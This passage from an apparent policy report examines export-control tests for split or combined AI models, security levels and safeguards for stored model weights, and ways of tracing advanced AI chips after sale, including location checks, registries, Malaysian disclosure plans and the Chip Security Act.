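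None of the three rules was clearly written with joined experts in mind. Suppose ten organizations each use 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train an expert for the same open model, which took 3 × 10²⁵. 4E091 would have exempted each expert, because its training stayed within the allowance and the base and expert together took only 5 × 10²⁵. The joined model took 2.3 × 10²⁶ operations if the base is counted once, or 5 × 10²⁶ if it is counted again for every expert. BIS forbade counting an operation twice when models learn from each other's data, and the same principle makes sense here. But the company that joins the experts may do no training at all, in which case the EU's ratio alone would not make it a provider.

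### Four possible tests

A future control on weights could use any of four tests. The table shows the result of each test for the three shards held by independent companies, an adapter that adds dangerous knowledge to an open model, and the ten experts. The first three tests use the limits in 4E091, before any adjustment for better open models.

| Test | Three shards | Adapter for an open model | Ten experts |
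|---|---|---|---|
| Count each part | License for each | No license | No license |
| Count parts under common control | No license | No license | No license unless one owner has enough of them |
| Count what is assembled | License once someone joins them | No license | License once someone joins them |
| Judge by capability | License if the joined model is dangerous and someone could collect the parts | License if the adapter adds enough danger | License if the joined model is dangerous |

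The main advantage of counting each part is that exporters need to know only what they are sending. BIS already treats servers this way, since a single controlled chip is enough to put a server under 4A090. If every learned value counts, as it did in 4E091, exporters can't avoid the rule by dividing a file. But the rule also covers harmless fragments. A researcher who sends a colleague in Brazil one layer of a closed model, to study how it represents grammar, would need the same license as someone sending the whole model. The test also overlooks parts that take little compute to train. An adapter for a model with 70 billion weights, trained on 40 million tokens, takes about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a millionth of the allowance for open models.

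If three subsidiaries of one developer each held one of a model's three shards, the developer would have the whole model. A test of common control would count those shards together, building on the parent-company rules that BIS already applies to chips. Companies can also be expected to know what their own subsidiaries hold. But the test fails when the shards have independent owners, which is what makes dispersed models difficult to regulate. It also needs a careful definition of control. A hosting company might store all three encrypted shards for a customer without being able to read any of them, so it would be better to define control by who has the decryption keys than by who stores the files.

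One argument for regulating the assembled model is that the parts work as a model only after they are joined. Parts that are useless on their own could circulate freely, and the duty would fall on whoever makes something dangerous out of them. The EAR contain a loose precedent, because anyone who uses a key to release controlled technology needs authorization even if they release it only to themselves. But this approach would be hard to enforce, because no authority would see users join the parts on their own machines. Adding up the operations used to train each part may also overstate what the joined model can do. BIS based its threshold on evidence that performance rises with computation for a given model design, and ten separately trained experts are a different design from one large model.

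The treatment of keys in section 734.19 suggests a way to move the duty back to the sender. A part would need the same authorization as the complete model if the sender knows that the recipient has, or will get, the rest. The first two shards could then go to unconnected companies without a license, but sending the third to someone who already has the other two would require one. The rule would not burden a researcher who has only a single layer. Its weakness, as with the chip rules, is that much depends on what a sender knows and can later deny knowing.

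Only the capability test would cover the dangerous adapter. It measures what the government worries about, and it doesn't go out of date when developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation. But results vary with the skill of the testers, and exporters need an answer before they ship. As far as anyone outside the government can tell, the Fable 5 order was a judgment of this kind. It allowed officials to act within days of a release, but it gave other developers no published standard for judging their own models.

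The number of possible combinations also makes testing difficult. An open model with 20 adapters allows 190 pairs of adapters and more than a million possible sets. Roland and colleagues found that adapters can interfere with each other, so an evaluator can't infer the result for a set from the results for its members. Regulators could test only the combinations that suppliers recommend or users commonly run, but they would have to repeat some tests whenever a developer published a better base model.

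## How should weights be protected when held in several places?

An export license determines who may receive a model's weights, but it doesn't prevent their theft from a company that holds them lawfully. The developer has to defend each additional site that holds a copy.

Most ways of spreading work over many sites, including DiLoCo and reinforcement learning, put a full copy of the model at each site. Serving users creates more copies, even inside one building. A terabyte of weights fills the memory of 12.5 H100s, so in practice each copy takes two eight-chip servers, and a site with 10,000 H100s can run 625 copies.

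The number of separately run sites matters more than the number of copies. The 625 copies are all behind one fence and managed by one staff. Ten sites run by ten companies have ten sets of administrators and repair technicians, and their traffic passes through other parties' equipment. The sites may also be subject to ten legal systems, and a court or security service in any of them could order the local company to hand over what it stores. A group like the 40 universities that pool their chips could hardly keep a model secret, because every member would have all of it.

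### Five levels of security

The field's usual vocabulary comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. The report identified 38 kinds of attack and estimated which attackers could carry out each, according to an account of the same title by Irregular, a coauthor's company. From this it defined five security levels (SL), each named for the strongest attacker a system should be able to stop.

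| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunist | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime group or insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agency, ordinary operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Leading state agency, top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

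If ten sites hold full copies of a model, and nine meet SL4 but one meets SL2, the model is protected only to SL2. Nevo and colleagues therefore advised developers to keep all copies on a few closely monitored systems and to give fewer people access.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published an initial version of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the first standard for how developers should build a Security Level 5 (SL5) facility. It adds 43 controls to the US government's general security catalog and aims for protection against states by 2028 or 2029. It begins with buildings, hardware and staff because these take years to prepare. More than 50 participants, including AI developers, chip suppliers and national security officials, work with the task force behind the standard, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

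The standard fits poorly with distributed training. It confines each protected store of weights to a single facility and requires encrypted physical media for transfers that exceed the store's limit on outgoing data. Updates over that limit would have to go by courier, which can't work when sites in different cities exchange them every 38 minutes. The task force lists distributed training under these conditions as an open problem and has asked for ideas.

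The levels also become harder to meet over time. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5, partly because AI models will make less well-funded attackers more capable. A system built to stop a million-dollar operation in 2024 may not stop one with the same budget in 2028.

Developers say little about which security level they meet. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force said developers' levels were not public and gave only a personal estimate. That month Anthropic announced stricter protections for Claude Opus 4. They were designed to stop most attackers, but not state programs or sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's policy also required it to document how a model would meet the same standard on a partner's machines. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 used RAND's levels, recommending SL2 for some dangerous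 capabilities and SL4 for models that could automate AI research. These are targets, and outsiders cannot check whether either company meets them at every site.

### What the government required of data centers

The US government briefly set security conditions of its own. In October 2024, BIS extended its validated end user program, which is for approved buyers, to data centers. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, an operator that met strict requirements once could then receive chips under a general authorization. BIS wanted a high standard of physical and digital security. Applicants had to describe their buildings, networks, staff vetting, suppliers and customers, and accept inspections.

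According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the AI Diffusion Rule kept the program and added a version for companies from other countries, which could build only in specified places. The conditions included additional safeguards for stored weights and cybersecurity equivalent to FedRAMP High, the strictest US baseline for cloud services that handle unclassified government data. These conditions would have set a minimum standard for all of a company's data centers, even if they were in many countries.

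BIS abolished the program in November 2026, as Katten notes, and no general security standard replaced it. The new duties on data centers mainly concern who uses the computing, so an operator that checks every customer's owners can comply and still store weights insecurely.

The closest remaining conditions apply to exports of the H200 and similar chips to China and Macau. Besides customer checks, BIS requires the recipient to demonstrate "sufficient security procedures", which according to Pillsbury include physical security for the chips. This policy mainly protects chips, and BIS did not present it as a replacement for the data center program. An American developer that keeps its best model in a Brazilian data center still faces no general export rule on how to guard the weights.

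Other laws partly fill this gap. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights. The EU's voluntary code of practice calls for them to state which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders, but neither specifies a RAND level.

### Splitting the key

Encryption protects stored copies well because a thief can't use an encrypted file without the key. The developer's main task is therefore to protect the key. If one person has it, that person could be bribed or threatened, or could be careless.

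A threshold scheme divides the key among several custodians. In a three-of-five scheme, any three can rebuild the key, but two together learn nothing about it. The method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, relies on the fact that three points determine a parabola and two do not. Suppose the key is the number 42. The developer picks two random numbers, here 7 and 3, and calculates a piece for each custodian:

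piece for custodian x = 42 + 7x + 3x²

| Custodian | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piece | 52 | 68 | 90 | 118 | 152 |

Custodians 3, 4 and 5 can recover the key by multiplying their pieces by fixed numbers and adding the results: 10 × 90 − 15 × 118 + 6 × 152 = 42. Custodians 1, 2 and 3 use different multipliers and get the same answer: 3 × 52 − 3 × 68 + 1 × 90 = 42. Custodians 4 and 5 alone can draw a parabola through their two points for any key, so they can't tell which key is right. Real systems use very large numbers and keep only remainders after division by a prime, so that two custodians can't work out even whether the key is odd.

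The scheme protects against both theft and loss. If each custodian independently has a 5 percent chance per year of giving up a piece, the chance that at least three do is about 0.12 percent. If each has the same chance of losing a piece, the chance of losing the key is equally small. But these events are independent only if the custodians have different employers, software and governments. If three of them are in one country, a court there could obtain the key with a single order.

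Split keys do little to protect a model in use, because the machine that runs it needs readable weights in its memory, often for months. A developer with a hundred sites also can't ask three people to approve every restart, so it will probably use programs as custodians. The scheme then depends on how well those programs can verify that a machine requesting the key is trustworthy.

### Protected processors

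Some processors can help with this by keeping data encrypted or isolated while it is in use. Their makers call this confidential computing, and the H100 was the first widely used AI accelerator to support it. The processor shields its working memory from the server's owner. It also uses a secret key from the factory to sign a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the processor and the software it is running. Each custodian program checks the attestation and releases its piece of the decryption key only if the processor and software are on an approved list. A hosting company in Brazil could then run an American developer's model, but its administrators could not read the weights.

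The developer now has to trust the chip's maker and the approved software, since a flaw in either could expose the weights at every site at once. The makers' guarantees also generally don't cover attacks by someone with the equipment and time to work on the hardware itself. That is a serious limit when the developer doesn't trust the site's owner, so protected processors don't replace guards and inspections. For SL5, the task force doesn't yet know whether suitable accelerators will be available in time, or whether checks on what the chips are running will work for training.

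Weights are also harder to protect when owners pool their hardware, because older accelerators often lack these features and a model that spans many chips needs protection on every chip and on the links between them. Requiring this protection would exclude some of the hardware that makes decentralized training possible.

### Caps on outgoing data

Another safeguard is to cap the rate at which data can leave a site, since weights are much larger than answers. At 1 megabit per second, a terabyte of weights would take about 93 days to leave, giving the developer that long to notice an unexplained flow of data. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced an early version of such a limit.

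If ten sites each hold a copy and each has the same limit, a different tenth of the file could leave each site, and the whole terabyte would be out in just over nine days without any site exceeding its limit. The limit therefore has to cover all the sites together. Limiting each site to 0.1 megabits per second would bring the time back to 93 days. The developer could also let the sites share a single limit, which suits uneven demand better but requires a monitoring system that connects them all.

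The developer should base the cap on the smallest version of the model that would still be useful. Storing 16-bit weights at 4 bits shrinks a terabyte to 250 gigabytes and cuts the transfer time from 93 days to 23. The cap only delays theft, so someone also has to watch the traffic and be able to stop it.

Busy services need to send out far more data. At four bytes per token, 1 megabit per second carries about 31,000 tokens per second, enough for roughly a thousand people receiving 30 tokens per second each. A million simultaneous users need about 1 gigabit per second, and at that speed a terabyte could leave in a little over two hours, so a cap on total traffic is almost useless. The developer would have to send answers through a separate gateway that passes only text and limits each customer, and apply the strict cap to everything else.

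Training across sites conflicts with the cap more directly. In the earlier example of a model with 10 billion weights, each site sends a compressed update of 5 gigabytes every 38 minutes. At 1 megabit per second, sending one update would take 11 hours. The developer has to exempt the links between training sites, which in effect puts all the sites inside one security boundary. The cap then works only if every site enforces it on its other connections.

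### Does splitting a model make theft harder?

If a site isn't secure enough for the whole model, the developer can give it only a shard. Advocates of splitting say that a thief then has to break into many sites to get the whole model. Critics answer that every added site gives attackers another way in. A calculation supports both claims. Suppose an attacker has a 2 percent chance per year of breaking into any one site, independently of the others.

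| Arrangement | Chance that the attacker gets the model | Chance that the attacker breaks into at least one site |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model at one site | 2% | 2% |
| Full copies at ten sites | 18% | 18% |
| One shard at each of ten sites | Practically zero | 18% |

Splitting makes theft harder only if the sites hold shards. Full copies, which are more common today, make it easier.

Calling the risk "practically zero" is also too optimistic. If half of each site's risk comes from management software that all ten use, one flaw in that software can expose every shard, and the chance of losing the model returns to about 1 percent. An attacker may also collect shards gradually, so Long and colleagues proposed changing them every 30 seconds. Splitting the weights works best when the shard holders have little in common, but those holders are also the hardest to supervise.

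Besides the risk of theft, a single shard holder that fails or cheats can stop the model or corrupt its answers. The chance of a break-in at one or more of the ten sites is 18 percent whether they hold shards or copies. If each site works 99 percent of the time, all ten work at once only 90 percent of the time. With a second copy of every shard, a complete set is available 99.9 percent of the time, but this requires twenty sites.

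Holding weights at several sites also gives up an advantage they have over other secrets. A later RAND report points out that a developer can keep its weights in one place and secure them there, whereas the techniques behind them are spread across code, documents, messages and people's minds. Every site that helps train a model needs some of that code, and perhaps some of those people, so a thief who gets no usable weights from a site may still learn how to build a similar model.

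For a closed frontier model, a few strongly defended sites are safer than many with ordinary defenses. If a developer has to use a site it doesn't fully trust, splitting the weights into shards makes sense as an addition to encryption and protected processors.

### Keeping hazardous knowledge in separate modules

A developer could also divide a model by area of knowledge. Some questions are harmless from a vaccine researcher but worrying from someone else, and a model can't tell the difference from the text because users can lie about their background. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) therefore proposes that developers refuse such questions by default and answer them for users who have proved their identity. In its example, basic biology stays open to everyone, gene-editing protocols require an identity check (less than $2 per user), and details of viral surface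 proteins require a biosafety certificate.

In one version of the proposal, the model stores its virology knowledge in a separate expert module and activates that module when a question requires it. A separate program detects this, checks the user's credentials and blocks the answer if they are missing. Anyone who kept the module off to avoid the check would also lose access to the knowledge inside it. Wybitul calls this version entirely theoretical.

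Roland and colleagues have since tested part of the idea with GRAM, their method for storing sensitive subjects in removable modules. One training run with four modules yields 16 combinations of subjects. Switching on all four modules together did not weaken any of them, whereas adapters did weaken when combined. Training separate models on filtered data for just five combinations took five times as much computation. In a test on children's stories, GRAM learned the topics it was supposed to keep as well as an ordinary model that had completed 95 percent of its training, while the separate models matched one that had completed 96 percent. When the researchers increased the number of removable topics from 4 to 20, the separation weakened somewhat but still held.

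They also compared GRAM with a method that tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. Brief retraining mostly undid the erasure but recovered much less of what GRAM had removed. In GRAM, however, the operator chooses the modules in advance, so the experiments don't show whether a model can reliably request the right module itself. Wybitul's credential check depends on the model being able to do this.

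Modules could reduce the exposure of dispersed weights. A developer might place the general model at a hundred sites and the virology module at only two of them. Someone who stole the weights from one of the other 98 would get a model without most of its specialized virology knowledge, although further training could restore some of it. The two sites would each need the general model as well as the module, because GRAM adds the module's output in every layer. With 32 layers and a 20-millisecond round trip for each, a remote module would add 0.64 seconds per token, or more than five minutes for a 500-token answer. Sending verified users' questions to the two sites would be faster.

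Access limits that rely on safeguards don't have this benefit. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so a site that serves the more restricted version presumably still stores the knowledge behind both. A credential check likewise protects a module only while the developer is running it, because a thief who has both the module and the general model can ignore the check.

Wybitul estimates that requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect 0.85 percent of queries. He compares this with a set of existing safety filters that wrongly refuse about 0.5 percent. The burden seems acceptable for one field, but it would grow as developers added chemistry, cybersecurity and other fields. It would also fall mostly on the specialists who have the best reasons to ask.

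Verification links people's names to sensitive questions, which risks surveillance and leaks. Wybitul recommends clear privacy policies and logging systems that protect users' identities. Because some countries don't issue the certificates a developer might demand, he also suggests manual approval for researchers there. That would help a virologist whose country issues no biosafety certificate, but the developer's staff would have to judge unfamiliar institutions case by case and could admit an impostor or turn away a legitimate researcher.

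## Can dispersed chips be traced after sale?

A counting rule only works if someone knows where the chips are and how customers use them. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne for the think tank IAPS, concluded that export officials had no accurate and reliable way to learn where buyers had deployed AI chips. That mattered less when officials mainly approved or refused single shipments. Limits on remote access require officials to track how computing power accumulates and what customers do with it, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026).

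Tracing a chip after sale involves three questions that need separate answers: where the chip is, who uses it, and whether it is part of a larger training run. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) relays a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, a subsidiary of Megaspeed, ran NVIDIA chips in a Johor data center for the Chinese company Alibaba. Megaspeed says it takes its export control duties seriously, and Malaysian agencies were still checking the claims in late November. If the report is right and the chips never left Johor, even a perfect location check would not have flagged a problem. Knowing that Alibaba was the customer would still not show whether the chips were serving online shoppers or helping to train a model.

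*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 proposed mechanisms by how close they are to use. It does not rate rewards for informants. The table combines its ratings with the three questions.

| Means | Where is the chip? | Who uses it? | Part of a larger run? | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | Last reported address | Owner only | No | Near-term |
| Location check | Roughly | No | No | Near-term, with simple versions in use |
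| Renewable license | Only if renewal requires it | Only if renewal requires it | No | Needs research |
| Networking limit | No | No | Blocks some runs but reports nothing | Speculative on the chip itself |
| Power and import records | Country or site | No | Rough hints | Usable now |
| Inspection | Yes, on the day | Partly, from records | Partly, from records | Usable now |
| Informant | If the person knows | If the person knows | If the person knows | Depends on the law |

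### Registries of chips

A registry gives every advanced chip an identifier and records each change of owner until someone scraps the chip, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. The first entry is easy to get, because fewer than two dozen factories made chips more advanced than the 14-nanometer generation in 2023. Later entries depend on owners reporting their sales. A 1 percent error rate in a registry of a million H100s would leave 10,000 chips misrecorded, enough to put 13 restricted companies over the American threshold of 12 million TPP.

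In the example of the 40 universities, a complete registry would list 1,000 H100s under 40 owners. Officials could count the chips by owner, city or country, but the entries would not show that all the chips were training the same model. A registry of owners also would not show who rents the chips.

### Location checks based on signal delay

A location check relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted "landmark" server at a known address sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. Light covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond, so for a round trip of 10 milliseconds:

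maximum distance = 300 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 kilometers

Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so a chip connected by fiber could be at most 1,000 kilometers away. It is probably closer, because cables take detours and machines need time to reply. But officials can only rely on the 1,500-kilometer limit, because the signal may have traveled by radio, at nearly the full speed of light.

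If the landmark is in Singapore, this result rules out mainland China, since even Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometers away. The same result from a landmark in Hanoi would not, because southern China is well within range. An operator can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows. The check can therefore prove that a chip is near a landmark but not that it is far from one, since a slow reply may only mean that the operator delayed it or the network was busy.

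Several landmarks together narrow the area. Estimates of how precisely they can do so vary:

- The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles with a dozen or more landmarks.
- The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which also supports mandatory checks, puts it at about 50 miles.
- Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts it at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

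Light in fiber takes a third of a millisecond to travel 20 miles and back. Locating a chip to within 20 miles is usually enough to identify the country, but not always, since much of Johor, in Malaysia, is within 20 miles of Singapore. Two unrelated data centers in the same city would look like one place, so this accuracy is not enough to enforce a rule that counts computing power by site.

The cost seems modest. Ansari reports Brass and Aarne's estimate that several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* says good accuracy worldwide would take more landmarks, just under 500. It also quotes a former Intel engineer who thinks NVIDIA would only need to update its chips' firmware. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful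 demonstration on H100s.

The method depends on the secrecy of the key that identifies the chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access might extract the key, and a reply would then no longer prove that it came from the right chip. They propose identifying each chip by small differences in its hardware. This approach recognized chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small tests.

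### What NVIDIA has built

In December 2025 NVIDIA announced optional software, later named Fleet Intelligence, for monitoring large numbers of its chips. The company said at the time that its chips contained no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. A small program on each server reports power use, temperature and errors to an NVIDIA service. The program's code is public, and the program can't change how a chip works.

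NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence software estimates a chip's location from the delay between the chip and NVIDIA's servers. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* compares its accuracy to guessing a location from an internet address. Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running* says the aim is to identify the country. The software can also check a chip's signed statement about its identity and firmware, but NVIDIA supports this only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Since others have demonstrated signed location checks on the older H100, NVIDIA may be able to close this gap with software.

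On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA said it would require its Fleet Intelligence software at non-US "neoclouds", companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the software is free and that operators can use its records in BIS audits. NVIDIA said the software covered more than 100,000 chips. No outsider has checked that number, and it is small for a company that sells such chips by the million. Voltgrid News points out that NVIDIA gave no start date, no list of chip models and no penalty for operators that refuse.

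The software can only report on chips whose operators install it. A chip that doesn't report is suspicious only if someone has a list of the chips that should, so location checks work best with a registry.

### Licenses that a chip must renew

*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, RAND, 2024) examines features that might let companies export chips without a license that would otherwise be required. One, offline licensing, builds the license into the chip. If the operator doesn't renew it in time, the chip drops to 1 percent of its performance, so 1,000 H100s would do the work of ten. Ansari notes that the study compares this to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks processor features for paying customers.

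Another design, by the engineer James Petrie, spreads thousands of tiny circuits across the chip. Each circuit controls a piece of the chip's logic and has an allowance that shrinks as the chip computes. A circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use less than half a percent of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari thinks this transistor budget looks tight once a designer adds defenses against tampering.

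Such a chip could also measure how much computing it has done, so an authority could license a quantity of training instead of a number of chips. The H100 already counts its operations for debugging, but its operator can access the counters through the firmware. Aarne and colleagues estimated that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop a secure version and another four years to deploy it widely. If chipmakers started in early 2027, such chips would be common sometime between 2032 and 2035, and most chips already sold would never have the feature.

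Ansari thinks the main objection is political. Whoever renews the licenses could slow down another country's hospitals and banks as well as its AI developers, and few governments would accept that from the United States. Petrie and others have suggested requiring several governments to agree first, but nobody has worked out the details.

### Why networking limits lose force and registries don't

Kulp and colleagues also describe a "fixed set". A group of chips that the maker has approved in advance, called a pod, could exchange data at full speed, but links to chips outside the pod would be slow. A related proposal, which grew out of a BIS request for comments, would limit these outside links to 1 gigabyte per second. This was meant to let a buyer run a model on a pod but not combine many pods into a training cluster.

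Low-communication training undermines the proposed bandwidth limit. In the earlier example of a model with 10 billion weights, a full update is 20 gigabytes and 100 steps take 38 minutes. At the limit of 1 gigabyte per second, one exchange takes 20 seconds. A pod that exchanges updates after every step spends only 53 percent of its time computing, so the limit is a real obstacle to ordinary training, but exchanging every 100 steps raises that share to 99 percent. Covenant-72B's participants used slower links than the proposed limit would allow.

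A stricter limit would burden scientists whose climate or physics simulations run across many chips and often can't wait 100 steps to exchange data. Ansari found no published analysis of what speed limit would stop frontier training but still allow this work.

Registries remain useful because a dispersed training run still needs about as many chips as a central one. They would become less useful if developers found ways to train capable models on far fewer chips, or could buy from chipmakers that don't take part, most obviously Chinese ones. Ansari warns that all controls built into hardware depend on TSMC, Samsung and Intel continuing to dominate advanced chip production.

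### Power and import records in Malaysia

Large training runs use a lot of electricity at a steady rate. BLOOM, an open model from 2022, used an average of about 150 kilowatts during training. Electricity meters and infrared images can therefore help officials find a large undeclared data center, but they are much less useful for counting chips. The 758 H100s needed to exceed the American threshold use about 1.1 megawatts with cooling, so at a 100-megawatt site, a measurement error of just over 1 percent would equal the power used by all of them. Newer chips also do more computing per watt.

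Import records can show how many chips entered a country. On November 12, 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced that data centers would have to disclose their electricity use and how many AI chips they import. *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports his explanation that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centers, imported chips and then sent them abroad again. A few days later, BIS released a rule that names Malaysia among five countries with "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" (The Vanguard USA, 2026). Malaysia had approved 117 data center projects, of which 55 were operating.

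Suppose a buyer reports importing 1,000 H100s, which would draw about 1.4 megawatts under full load. If the buyer's electricity meter shows only 0.4 megawatts for months, the chips may be idle, still in boxes or gone. Officials can't determine which from the meter records alone, but they can use them to decide where to look.

The requirement is not yet law. Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that the government is considering it, and a broader data center bill is due in parliament in 2027. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that the requirement will cover only chips under US export controls. Johari has not said whether operators must give serial numbers. Without them, officials couldn't match a chip to a registry or tell whether two reports refer to the same chip.

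The plan also does little to identify who uses the chips. Johari's ministry was still collecting details from operators about their customers in China and had none yet. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told the newspaper that confidentiality agreements bind most operators, and that companies providing only space, power and cooling may know little about who ultimately uses the computing power. He suggested a secure, confidential way to report such customers.

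### Inspections and informants

Inspections need no new technology, and checking a sample of chips is often enough. If 100 of the 1,000 chips at a site are missing, an inspector who checks 30 random serial numbers has a 96 percent chance of finding that at least one is missing. If only ten are missing, the inspector has to check about 260 for a 95 percent chance. Inspectors can also ask for customer records, which a location check can't provide.

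Dispersal mainly makes inspections more expensive. Inspecting the 1,000 chips at the 40 universities would take 40 visits instead of one. BIS has had more money for such work since Congress raised its budget by $44 million, and the administration has asked for another $215 million. Jason Oxman, who heads a trade association of 80 technology companies, endorsed that request in testimony to a House subcommittee in April 2026.

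Informants can answer all three questions, because an engineer or salesperson may know where the chips went, who pays for them and what they are training. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill that Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025, would pay informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting fines. An illegal sale of 1,000 H100s at $30,000 each is worth $30 million, and the civil penalty can be twice that, so a reward could reach $18 million. That is enough to tempt someone inside a smuggling network to report it, though it might also tempt an employee with a grudge to make a report based on weak evidence. Rewards help less where the government can't collect the fine or where speaking to American officials is dangerous.

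### How many chips are smuggled?

Nobody has a reliable count of the AI chips smuggled into China. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a median of 140,000. If these were all H100s, the lowest figure would be 13 times the American threshold and the median about 185 times. The range is wide because the estimate relies on press reports, court cases and traders' claims, which may cover only a small part of the trade or count the same chips twice.

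CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* cites analysts who put the number at more than a million since 2022, but that figure refers to NVIDIA chips with deliberately reduced performance, not smuggled top-end chips. Criminal cases give firmer evidence about individual shipments. The Senate Banking Committee cited several in a June 2026 letter to NVIDIA, including one from March 2026. But prosecutors only charge the cases they discover, so even a complete list would give only a minimum count of smuggled shipments.

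### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make some form of tracing compulsory. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version a House committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export, reexport or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification of whether a chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern, as far as practicable and with techniques feasible when the bill becomes law. The department could choose from several options, including location signals and periodic audits at the buyer's site.

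The bill was close to passing in early December 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on December 3 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defense bill. Both chambers still had to vote on the defense bill, whose final text was not yet public. If it becomes law that month, the department will have until December 2027 to act.

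The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) objects to "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". It adds that complex and costly features could undermine trust in American chips around the world.

Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarizes an MIT Technology Review interview in which Bill Foster, a cosponsor and former physicist, answered the first objection. He said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately, though never in writing, that of course they could track chips. NVIDIA did not comment. Less than three weeks later, it announced that it would require its own location software, which makes it hard to argue that simple location checks are infeasible. The objection is stronger against secure hardware features, but the bill doesn't require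 them. The cost objection also applies mainly to hardware, since a software check is cheap compared with redesigning a chip.

The concern about trust is better founded. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip and cited American proposals for tracking chips. Oxman told Congress that allies also had doubts about US technology, though he called those doubts unfounded. Supporters reply that a location check is not a backdoor if the owner controls the software and can see how it works. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the bill prohibits kill switches, but the clause it quotes says only that the bill may not be construed as requiring them, which doesn't stop a chipmaker from adding one. Buyers may also notice that NVIDIA's software went from optional to compulsory for some customers within a year.

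Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that location tracking doesn't fit how companies build, deploy and move chips. The option of on-site audits partly answers this objection, but Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, and a company that knows the date can prepare. The Commerce Department could fix this by requiring audits at short notice. It could do less about chips that are already abroad and stay with the same owner, because the quoted text doesn't seem to cover them.

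The bill addresses only where a chip is. Congressional leaders have put provisions about Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad in a different measure, the AI Overwatch Act, which they plan to attach to the same defense bill.

### Is a chip part of a larger run?

Neither bill, as described so far, would show which chips are training the same model. According to Ansari, software that analyzes usage data recognized training with 95 percent accuracy for ten model designs, though nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 jobs, 20 of which are AI training, and the software is 95 percent accurate for both training and non-training jobs. It would find 19 of the 20 training jobs but also wrongly flag 49 others.

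Even a correct label doesn't show which jobs belong together. According to another RAND analysis, BLOOM's training, about 5.8 × 10²³ operations, could in theory look like 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations each.

A proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit comes closest to an answer. Each chip would occasionally save a short fingerprint of the weights it was working on, and inspectors would compare the records of a sample of chips. In the original form of DiLoCo, all sites start each round from identical weights. If the chips saved fingerprints at that moment, the fingerprints would match even across unrelated providers, without revealing the model. Decoupled DiLoCo would be harder to detect this way, because its sites merge fragments at different times and may never hold exactly the same weights. Ansari classes the method as needing research, and existing chips would need new firmware to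 save fingerprints.

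## Which governments can act when the pieces lie in different countries?

Suppose a developer in Britain rents 1,000 H100s to train a model, with 600 in a large data center in Malaysia and 400 in another in Japan. A cloud company based in Singapore owns the chips and runs both sites. The developer stores the finished weights on a server in Germany.

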